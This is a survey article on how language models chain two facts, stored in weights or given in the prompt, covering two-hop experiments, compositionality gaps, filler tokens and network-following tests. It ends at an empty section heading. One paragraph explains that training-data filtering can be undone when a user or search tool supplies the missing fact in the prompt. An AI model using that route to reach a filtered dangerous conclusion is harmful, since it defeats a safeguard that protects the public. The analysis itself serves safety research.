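# How language models combine a fact in the prompt with a fact stored in their weights

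## Two-hop questions and the two places a fact can be held

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first identifies the subject of the second. For example, answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires knowing whom Russ married and where that person was born. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often get such questions wrong when they must answer immediately, even if they can state each fact separately. They usually do better when the facts are in the prompt, the text a model receives before it responds. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) on two-hop questions, both with the facts in the prompt and from memory, and allowed no reasoning before the answer. The models got every question right with the facts in the prompt. From memory, they answered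 37–64% correctly, on questions where they had already shown that they knew both facts.

Russ comes from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, who made up 693 chains of this sort so that no model could have met them before. His chain consists of two facts, and each fact has three parts, an entity, a relation and another entity:

- (Russ, spouse, Hay)
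- (Hay, birth city, Showing)

In general, the first fact is (e₁, r₁, e₂) and the second is (e₂, r₂, e₃). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function, so r₁(e₁) = e₂ and the answer to the whole question is r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃. In this example, birth city(spouse(Russ)) = Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which appears in both facts but which the question refers to only as "Russ's spouse". Other authors use different notation. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) call the three entities the head, bridge and tail, and their example links Barack to his wife Michelle and then to her birth year, 1964.

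The order inside the brackets matters more than it would for a person. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A", a failure they named the reversal curse. So a model may be able to go from Russ to Hay but not from Hay to Russ.

### Stored and supplied facts

A stored fact is one that the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most stored facts come from pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers can add more through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. Balesni and colleagues added Russ and Hay to their models this way, training them on questions and answers they had written about each chain, with 30 paraphrases of each pair. A supplied fact is one written in the prompt, whether a user typed it, a document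 contained it or a search tool fetched it. A stored fact is present in every conversation, but a supplied fact is present only while the text containing it remains in the prompt. The research literature calls the two kinds parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge, and *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) gives a short history of work on both.

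There are also two ways to chain facts, whether they come from the prompt or the weights. In written reasoning (chain of thought in the literature), the model writes the intermediate steps before its answer, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. In silent composition (latent or no-CoT reasoning), the model must produce "Showing" straight away, so any use it makes of Hay happens inside the computation of the answer. Written reasoning puts the result of the first hop, "Hay", into the text the model reads from then on, much like a fact supplied by a user.

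A language model can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without writing "Texas". They found patterns of activity inside the model that represent Texas, and when they suppressed these and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

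Models do not always reach a correct answer this way. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) examined the internals of a small model, Llama 3 3B, while it gave film directors' birth years from film titles. On the questions it answered correctly, they could find no trace of the director. The formula r₂(r₁(e₁)) therefore describes the question, but we need experiments to determine whether a model computes the answer in that order.

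### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass upward through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) processes each position by itself. Both parts add their result to what is already there:

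new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

The feed-forward layers act as a kind of memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each one as a large set of key-value pairs. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key and outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 pieces of text that matched each key best. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in a particular word, and others were about meaning, such as text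 about television shows.

How models recall a single stored fact is known in some detail, at least for older models. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two GPT models complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Early feed-forward layers add many attributes associated with the company to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last position in the prompt. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the company's vector. These heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so it is a simplification to call the feed-forward layers the model's memory.

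On this account, a supplied fact sits at other positions in the text, where attention can fetch it, while a stored fact has to come out of the weights at a particular layer. Balesni and colleagues point out that silently composing two stored facts requires two such lookups, in order, in a single pass through the layers. If the model finds Hay only after passing the layers that hold his birthplace, it can no longer look up the birthplace in that pass. This is only one proposed reason for the failures.

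### The four cases

Each of the two facts can be stored in the weights or supplied in the prompt, which gives four cases. The prompts below all ask the same question, and where a fact is called "stored", we assume the model has learned it.

| First fact (Russ → Hay) | Second fact (Hay → Showing) | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| stored | stored | "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |
| supplied | stored | "Russ is married to Hay. In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |
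| stored | supplied | "Hay was born in Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |
| supplied | supplied | "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |

The two middle rows are the mixed cases, and they differ in what the model must retrieve from its weights. When the prompt supplies the first fact, it contains the bridge entity, and the model must retrieve the answer. When the prompt supplies the second fact, it contains the answer, and the model must retrieve the link from Russ to Hay. Researchers have studied these cases less than the top row. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which studies questions that combine a premise in the prompt with stored knowledge, notes that earlier work dealt mainly with stored facts alone.

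Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the fact that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked about Scala's creator or release year without repeating that fact. The experiment belongs in the top row because fine-tuning put the new fact in the weights, so both facts were held there. It is easy to put it in the second row by mistake, because one fact is new and the other is general knowledge.

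### What a fair test controls

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is evidence about chaining only if the model can recall both facts. Detkov and colleagues therefore asked about every link in a chain separately and dropped the chain for any model that missed one. But *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written reasoning helps models recall facts they otherwise cannot, and that this accounts for more of its benefit than breaking questions into steps does. So a model might pass the single-fact check by using written reasoning, then fail the two-hop question because it could not recall the fact without it. The single facts need testing under the same no-reasoning rule as the full question, as Balesni and colleagues did when they tested models on real-world facts.

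A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without chaining two facts. If some web page states where Russ's spouse was born, the model can memorise the answer whole. For real-world questions, Balesni and colleagues also asked versions that left out either the starting entity or the first relation, and discarded any question that a model could still answer. This catches lucky guesses and questions that can be answered from only part of their wording. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) objects that, after filtering of this kind, the two facts may still have appeared together in pretraining, and that nobody has controlled for this.

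One way to test whether a model chains facts, rather than recalling a memorized answer, is to invent the facts and put them in separate training documents. A correct answer then requires chaining, but a failure is harder to interpret because facts added by fine-tuning may behave differently from those learned in pretraining. Another way is to combine real facts that nobody would think to combine. For example, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. That combination probably doesn't appear in any training document, though there is no guarantee. This second design seems better for measuring what models can do with knowledge from pretraining.

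Supplied facts create a different problem, because the model can simply copy the answer from the prompt. In the third and fourth rows of the table, "Showing" is the only city in the prompt, so a model that ignores Russ will still get it right. To prevent this, researchers add decoys, which are irrelevant facts of the same form. Balesni and colleagues mixed ten other chains into the prompt in random order. Detkov and colleagues used sixteen, and when they tested supplied facts alone, they also gave every entity an invented name so that the model could not rely on memory.

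The decoys make it possible to calculate how well guessing would do. If eleven chains end in eleven different cities, a model that picks one of those cities at random is right about 9% of the time. With seventeen chains, the figure is about 6%. For questions without a list to pick from, Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Balesni and colleagues also compared the model's loss on the correct answers, which is low when the model gives them a high probability, with its loss on answers shuffled between questions. If the model gives "Showing" no higher probability for Russ than some other person's birthplace, it has learned nothing about the chain. This comparison can reveal partial success that accuracy misses, since a model may give the right city a higher probability without ranking it first.

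Finally, a test of silent composition requires the model to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and some models reason even when not asked to. Greenblatt counted an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Pro as wrong if it came with any reasoning, but acknowledged a small chance that the service sometimes withheld the model's reasoning.

The usual summary of such a test is the compositionality gap, a term from Press, Zhang and colleagues' *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). It is the share of two-hop questions that a model misses, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts:

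compositionality gap = (both facts known, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both facts known)

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, can recall both facts for 80 of them, and answers 32 of those 80 correctly. It gets the other 48 wrong, so its gap is 48 out of 80, or 60%. The gap excludes the 20 questions for which the model lacks at least one fact. Detkov and colleagues measured 37–64% accuracy when models used facts from memory, which is a gap of 36–63%. Their result for supplied facts is a gap of zero.

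Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, and Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models with four kinds of task. Some tasks were factual, such as finding an author's birth year from a book title, and others were not, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions. The measurement needs good controls, though, because a model that has memorised the combined answers will show a small gap without composing anything.

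### Data filtering and the missing fact

The mixed cases matter for safety because of data filtering, which means removing documents on a topic before training so that the model never learns their content. Suppose a dangerous conclusion takes two facts, and developers filter out one but leave the other, perhaps because it is in every textbook. The model can no longer reach the conclusion from memory, but a user or a search tool can add the missing fact to the prompt. This moves the question from the top row of the table to one of the middle rows. Models' poor performance at chaining two stored facts is weak evidence of how they perform in these mixed cases, and the user can also ask the model to reason in writing.

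## Composing two stored facts without written reasoning

Researchers have most often studied the case in which both facts are stored, and their results vary widely. Models that knew both facts almost never composed them without written reasoning in one experiment, but did so about a fifth of the time in another and more than half the time in some tests on real facts. Much of the difference comes from how the models learned the facts.

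### Two invented facts learned separately

The most complete failure comes from the experiment with Russ, Hay and Showing. Balesni and colleagues split their 693 invented chains into two groups. For 450 chains, the training data contained both single facts and also the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. These chains were there to teach the models how to compose. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, that makes:

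(450 chains × 4 kinds of question × 30) + (243 chains × 2 kinds of question × 30) = 68,580 training examples

A model should also be able to answer the 243 if it learned a general way of chaining facts from the 450, but not if it only memorised the 450 answers.

They trained four models on this data: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four then recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing, even though every test prompt included 20 worked examples and the researchers restricted the two open models to valid answers from the test set.

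The loss of the two open models showed no partial learning either. Throughout training, it was nearly the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled between questions.

Silent composition stayed at chance when the researchers removed the examples of written reasoning from the training data, although the models got worse at written reasoning. It also stayed at chance when they trained on the single facts alone. Two interventions in the model's layers, meant to put the facts in a usable order and to make the model represent the bridge entity, failed as well. The GPT-4o result deserves a little less weight than the others because GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini even with written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches GPT-4o new facts less well.

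*The Two-Hop Curse* first reported these results in November 2024 and made the general claim that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The name and the claim were both withdrawn after a further experiment produced a clear exception, and the current version of the paper describes language models as "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without written steps. Some later work still cites the old version for the unqualified claim that models cannot compose separately learned facts.

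### Two invented facts in the same document

Models do better when the two facts share a training document. In a variant of the experiment, Balesni and colleagues put Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birthplace in consecutive sentences and changed nothing else. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the held-out two-hop questions without written reasoning. Related facts in real documents are often further apart, so the researchers also tried putting other sentences between the two. Sentences about Russ's height and the couple's love of climbing had little effect on accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered it more, and facts about ten brought it down to chance, although the model's loss was still lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones.

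It is unclear how much of this is composition. A model that repeatedly sees "Russ" followed by "Showing" can learn to associate the two directly, without going through Hay, and Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Adding other couples to the document does not rule it out. A document that covers Russ and three other people contains four birthplaces, so a model that had learned only which cities appear near Russ would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy in this condition averaged about 5%. Someone who reran the experiment with a different random seed got about 25% and took it as a sign of real composition, but pure association could also produce that figure. The paper does not report how often the model's wrong answers came from the same document, which would help distinguish association from composition. When a reader raised this problem, one of the researchers was sympathetic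 to the view that success here should not count as true reasoning.

In tests on real knowledge, related facts often appear in the same training document. For example, a biography may name a person's spouse and the spouse's home town in the same paragraph. A model can then answer the two-hop question by association, so its success doesn't show how it would handle two facts that never appeared together.

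### An invented fact joined to a real one

The exception that led to the withdrawal is the experiment with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and her favourite programming language, Scala. Balesni and colleagues made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, which linked fictional people to real things such as languages and countries. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, repeating each run with three random seeds. They then asked a total of 63 kinds of question about properties of the real things, such as the year Nadia's favourite language came out.

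The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, and its loss was much lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. It could not have memorised these answers, because no pretraining document mentions Nadia and the fine-tuning data never mention the release year of Scala.

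The 20% accuracy understates how well the model composes facts, because it includes questions where the model lacks a fact it needs, such as when Scala came out. If the model had composed perfectly, it would have scored about 65%. It therefore correctly answered roughly 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%, of the questions for which it had both facts, a compositionality gap of around 70%. This estimate treats the averages as if they came from a single set of questions, but accuracy varied a lot between kinds of entity.

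The result also rules out the explanation that models failed with Russ because they cannot compose anything learned in fine-tuning, since the link from Nadia to Scala was learned in fine-tuning too. The two cases differ in the second fact and its bridge entity. Hay was a person who appeared only in two invented facts, whereas Scala appeared in many contexts in the pretraining data. Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for the contrast. They found the result surprising and left its cause open. They did not test a real first fact that leads to an invented second one, so the experiment shows only that a familiar bridge entity and a real second fact are together enough for some success.

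### What pretraining has to contain

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues studied how the training text about a bridge entity affects composition by controlling all the text their models were trained on. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. The training text contained ordinary biographies of everyone, in five paraphrased versions. For some people, the exposed group, it also contained combined statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. The rest were the unexposed group. Friends and enemies came from the same group, so an unexposed person's friend and enemy were also unexposed.

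The researchers pretrained small GPT-2-type models on this text from scratch. They then fine-tuned them on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed people. Before they added any combined statements, the models recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Including two-hop questions in the fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 8% for the exposed group and left it at 1% for the unexposed group.

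Combined statements in pretraining helped a great deal, but only for the people they were about:

| Combined statements in the pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people | Single-fact accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| sentences that do not name the friend | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| structured data that do not name the friend | 71% | 1% | 40% |
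| all of these, plus structured data that name the friend | 76% | 1% | 82% |

The last column shows whether the models still knew the single facts needed to answer the two-hop questions. In the third row, the models had forgotten many of the single facts about unexposed people, so their failure on two-hop questions about those people is little evidence that they couldn't combine facts. In the last row, they still knew 82% of those facts but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions. A model with the newer Llama design showed the same pattern. In one version of the test, it recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

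Even the high scores for exposed people may not reflect composition. The questions were new to the fine-tuning, but the pretraining text had already combined the facts about those people. Statements that spelled out the route from person to friend to birthday had no effect on their own. Statements that left out the friend worked well, and those are the ones that could teach a model to go straight from a person to the friend's birthday. Scores on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations for particular people and does not teach a reusable method.

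They also suggest that models can compose facts silently only if they saw combined statements in pretraining. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar limit. After very long training on artificial data, their small models learned to compose facts silently, but they still failed on facts that were not part of any combination in the training examples.

The condition is too strong, though, if it applies to every entity in a chain. Llama 3 8B could compose facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who appeared in no pretraining text. The two findings are compatible if only the bridge entity needs exposure. Ordinary text has many sentences that link other things to Scala, such as a company that uses it or a person who designed it. Karmim and colleagues cannot tell whether exposure of the bridge entity alone is enough, because their unexposed people were linked only to one another. Model size may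 also play a part, since the largest model they tried had 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama 3 8B. They argue that extra parameters cannot make up for a missing training signal, but they leave open whether ordinary long documents, which often mention related facts near each other, already provide that signal.

### Real facts that nobody has combined

Experiments with invented facts are well controlled, but most people want to know whether a model can combine facts it learned in the usual way. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on real two-hop questions, such as who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. Many models scored zero on most categories of question when they answered without written reasoning, but most had some success in at least half of the categories when they reasoned in writing. The gap seemed smaller for larger models, but they may have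 memorised more of the combined answers.

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, that deals with memorisation more directly. A typical question is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" They removed questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in a model's training text, and questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. Because the training data of most commercial models are secret, they had to search large public collections of text instead. That search may have missed some documents containing both the starting entity and the answer, so Balesni and colleagues are wary of strong conclusions about memorisation.

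The results depended on the type of bridge entity. The best models of 2024 composed 80% of the chains whose single facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Olympics question. An average over the two types would therefore describe neither. The gap would fit the idea that models need a familiar bridge entity, since many sentences are about a country, such as its capital, currency or leaders, while a year is more often a detail in a sentence about something else. However, the dataset was not designed to test this idea.

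### Newer models

Most questions in Greenblatt's dataset of unlikely combinations turn one fact into a number and use that number to pick out another fact. One example is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Greenblatt left out descriptions that work almost like names. A model may treat "the 17th US president" as another way of writing "Andrew Johnson", which would make a two-hop question about him effectively one-hop.

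Without written reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. In most of these questions the bridge entity is a number or a year. In SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 scored 5% when the bridge entity was a year. The two datasets use different questions and count results differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests large progress on a kind of chain that had been very hard.

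These percentages cover all the questions, including any for which a model didn't know one of the facts. Greenblatt checked whether the model knew the facts only for Claude Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly with written reasoning. Nearly all of its errors without written reasoning must therefore come from failing to combine facts it knew. Some of GPT-4's errors may come from not knowing one of the facts.

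Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4. Scores also depended on which facts were tested. On a subset of facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Detkov and colleagues measured scores in a similar range when models answered from memory on a different set of real facts.

Gemini may have used hidden reasoning, which Google does not let users switch off. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the Gemini figures at a bit under 10%. He limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Gemini also did poorly on four-hop questions, many of which it should have got right if it had been writing out the steps.

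A related test gives some idea of how much harder it is for models to use one recalled fact to look up another than to recall two facts independently. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. In his easier example, the model must add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, two numbers it can look up independently. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer in all 128 attempts and got 86% of similar questions right, so Gao's prediction has failed for simple combinations of facts. In the harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so it has to use the sum to look up another fact. Opus 4.5 got 7% of these right, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% on the easier version to 36% on the harder one.

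### Filler tokens

The 31% and 60% depend on a trick. Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Text of this kind, which has no bearing on the question, consists of what researchers call filler tokens. The model writes no reasoning, and no token passes through more layers than before. But the model has more positions at which to process the question before it must answer. The effect was large for some models and small for others:

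| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Greenblatt noted in an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, that models released before 2024 could not use filler, but that filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on a set of fairly easy competition maths problems.

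The effect also appears in open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?" Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. These scores are not comparable with Greenblatt's, because the second step is spelling, with only 26 possible answers. Rows of dots worked as well as numbers, but scrambled sequences worked less well, at least when the task was to add a number to a recalled fact. Filler placed before the question did not help.

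Brauer and colleagues also found signs that the models use the filler positions for computation. When they copied the internal state at those positions from one addition problem into another, the model's answer shifted towards the answer to the first problem. Separately, they gave DeepSeek pairs of facts to recall and add. On the questions it got wrong, its internal state contained both numbers but not their sum, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

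A test without filler can therefore underestimate silent composition. Ordinary prompts often contain a lot of text after the key information, and a capable model may be able to use that text as it uses filler, though none of these experiments tested this.

### What "models often fail" now means

Models have kept improving since Greenblatt's tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 kinds of task, with no written reasoning before the answer. Astra did at least as well on 33 of them, and its accuracy averaged 19.5 percentage points higher. On competition maths, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%, and filler raised Astra's score by up to another 12 points. The tasks range from arithmetic and chess puzzles to programming, so they are at best indirect evidence about chains of stored facts. However, Astra can also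 answer some questions that take four or five hops without written reasoning.

Models still often fail to compose two stored facts without written reasoning, but how often depends on the model and the pair of facts. If a developer fine-tunes a model on two new facts in separate documents, it probably won't be able to chain them without writing out the steps, though the evidence for this comes from four models from 2024. By then, the best models could usually chain two facts that were common knowledge if the bridge entity linking them was something like a country. The hardest case to predict is a pair of real facts with an obscure bridge entity, such as a technical term that appears in only a few documents. The model learned both facts in pretraining, as it did for the SOCRATES questions about countries, but it may know the bridge entity hardly better than the fine-tuned models knew theirs.

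## Composing two facts that are both in the prompt

Models combine two facts much more reliably when both are in the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* claims that the failures with stored facts do not extend to facts in the prompt, and treats the two cases as separate subjects. This is roughly true for short chains, at least with large recent models. On longer chains and more complicated problems, models also fail with facts in the prompt. In all of these tests, a model could in principle answer from the prompt alone, so the results don't show how well models combine a fact in the prompt with a stored one.

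### One chain among decoys

Balesni and colleagues' models failed to compose invented facts stored in their weights. The researchers then put facts of the same kind in the prompt and tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. The prompt also included ten decoy chains, and the facts were in random order, so Hay's birthplace could appear before his marriage to Russ, with several unrelated couples in between.

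The model got some of the questions right without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues describe this accuracy as "non-zero" and count it as successful composition. But guessing among the eleven cities would give 9% accuracy, so only a result well above that is evidence of chaining.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) that small models do sometimes guess in this way. They wrote chains of facts with made-up names, such as a species belonging to a genus and that genus to a family, and had models complete a sentence about the species' family. Llama 2 7B did this correctly when the prompt held only one chain. When they added a single decoy chain, the probability it gave the right family fell by half, to about the same as the probability it gave the decoy's family. It apparently picked the end of a chain without checking where the chain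 began. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also failed. All three models had only been pretrained.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one decoy each, Llama 2 usually found the right answer even when a prompt contained five chains.

### From the prompt, from memory, or both

Detkov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of supplied and stored facts, because they tested much larger models on the same kind of chain in both conditions. They built the chains from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 30 relations with a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's father. They kept 200 chains of each length, from one fact to six. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or in which a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one, as "Oxford" does in "University of Oxford".

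DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all scored 100% when the prompt contained the two facts, under invented names and among sixteen decoy chains. They scored 37–64% from memory. With three facts in the prompt they scored at least 94%, but accuracy fell quickly on longer chains. Kimi went from 99% at three facts to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek did no better than guessing at five facts, and Nemotron did no better at six. No model scored above 12% from memory on chains of four or more facts.

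Kimi's accuracy fell by 18% in relative terms when a fourth fact was added, by a further 28% with the fifth and by half with the sixth. If the model made random errors at a constant rate per fact, these relative drops would be equal. The pattern looks more like a model nearing a limit on how many steps it can carry out, though a few figures from one model can't establish that.

If anything, the comparison between prompt and memory is biased against the prompt, because only the prompt condition had decoys. The prompts with seventeen chains were longer, which might have helped the models as filler tokens do. But filler raised two-hop scores by at most 14 percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference.

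In a third condition, every fact was both stored in the model's weights and given in the prompt. The prompt gave the chain under its real names, among sixteen real decoy chains, so a model could use the text, its memory or both. Accuracy on chains of six facts was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. If models had used the two sources separately, accuracy would have been at most 35%, even if no question could be answered from both.

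It is unclear how memory helps here. It might supply a step that the model failed to follow in the text. Or it might only narrow down the candidates. For example, if a chain starts with a French film, the model may favour the French cities among the possible answers. Real names may also be easier for a model to keep apart than invented ones.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found a similar advantage for real names in longer texts. They generated two versions of an encyclopedia containing 161,000 facts, with the same sentences but real names in one and invented names in the other. For example, one question is who Ryan Reynolds's birth city was named after, and the invented version replaces his name with Derek Veylan. Models did better with the real names. Giving them passages from the encyclopedia through a search tool narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it.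 So a test with real documents can overstate how well a model would use supplied facts about unfamiliar things.

### Two steps through a network

The other half of *ImplicitHop* shows how quickly the advantage of having facts in the prompt can disappear. The prompt describes a random network of 50 to 60 points. Each point has a two-letter name and about three connections, which are listed in the form AB-CD. The model must answer questions about the points whose shortest route from a starting point is exactly one, two or three steps, and the prompt contains all the information it needs.

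| Task | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such point | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| List all such points | 71–100% | 12% at most | 12% at most |
| Count them | 43–69% | 16% at most | 16% at most |

Models also had to say whether a point was a given number of steps away. They were right 93–100% of the time for one step but only 49–56% for three, which is close to chance. Detkov and colleagues ran the benchmark on another twelve open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, and saw the same drop.

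When asked to name a point two steps from the start, the weakest model did worse than random guessing, and at three steps no model did clearly better than random guessing. By a rough calculation, about 14% of the points in a network of this size and density lie two steps from the start and about 25% lie three steps away, so naming a point at random would be right about that often.

The word "exactly" adds little difficulty, because two points that share a neighbour are directly connected only about 6% of the time. A model that followed any two connections without turning back would nearly always be right. Branching is a more likely cause of the difficulty. In a Wikidata chain, each relation leads to one entity, so there is a single bridge entity to find. In the network, the starting point has several neighbours, no relation names tell them apart, and the list may give a connection in either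 direction. Detkov and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

Models can follow more steps when there is less branching. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on star-shaped networks, in which several arms of equal length leave a central point. The prompt names the point at the end of one arm, and the model must name the first point on that arm. A model that works back from the end has only one way to go at each step, much as in a chain of facts. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than guessing on arms of up to five points, or seven when the prompt included worked examples. Doing better than guessing does not require answering most questions correctly.

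The number of steps mattered more than the amount of text. Without examples, models failed on a network of 13 points with two arms of six points each, though they solved larger networks with shorter arms. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route, they learned to solve networks with arms of twenty points after 20 training updates.

A shortage of layers does not explain these limits. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow k links written in its input with

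number of layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two links take three layers, and six links take four. The saving comes from doubling: once the model has worked out where each single jump leads, it can join two jumps into one, then join two of those. Even Llama 3 8B has 32 layers.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Models that Xu and colleagues trained only on arms of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing. But after training on shorter arms, the best model could handle arms of up to eight points. So a model could carry out the longer computation but could not learn it from right and wrong answers alone.

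### Lookup tables and large searches

Greenblatt ran a different test with Claude Opus 4.5, in which the prompt contained a table of every possible entry for each hop of a question. A question about a Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, came with a list of winners by year. When the prompt repeated the question and tables several times, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. When answering from memory, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

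Repetition probably helps because a model processes text from left to right. If a table comes before the question, the model can't use the question to identify the relevant row until it processes the table again.

These tables contained real facts, nearly all of which Opus 4.5 could also recall. Those facts were therefore in both the prompt and the weights, like the real names in Detkov and colleagues' third condition. But Greenblatt points out that the model doesn't need to know any of the facts to do the task, because it can match the exact text at every hop.

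Facts in the prompt are not always easier to combine than facts stored in the weights. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) gives a counterexample, a problem in which a model must compare attributes of two entities by searching through a very large set of facts. A small transformer that had learned the facts during very long training solved it almost perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same facts as text, and the only setup that beat random guessing had Gemini answer directly from retrieved facts. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had trained on this one task and the large ones had not, and both large models are now old.

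### Why success here says little about the mixed cases

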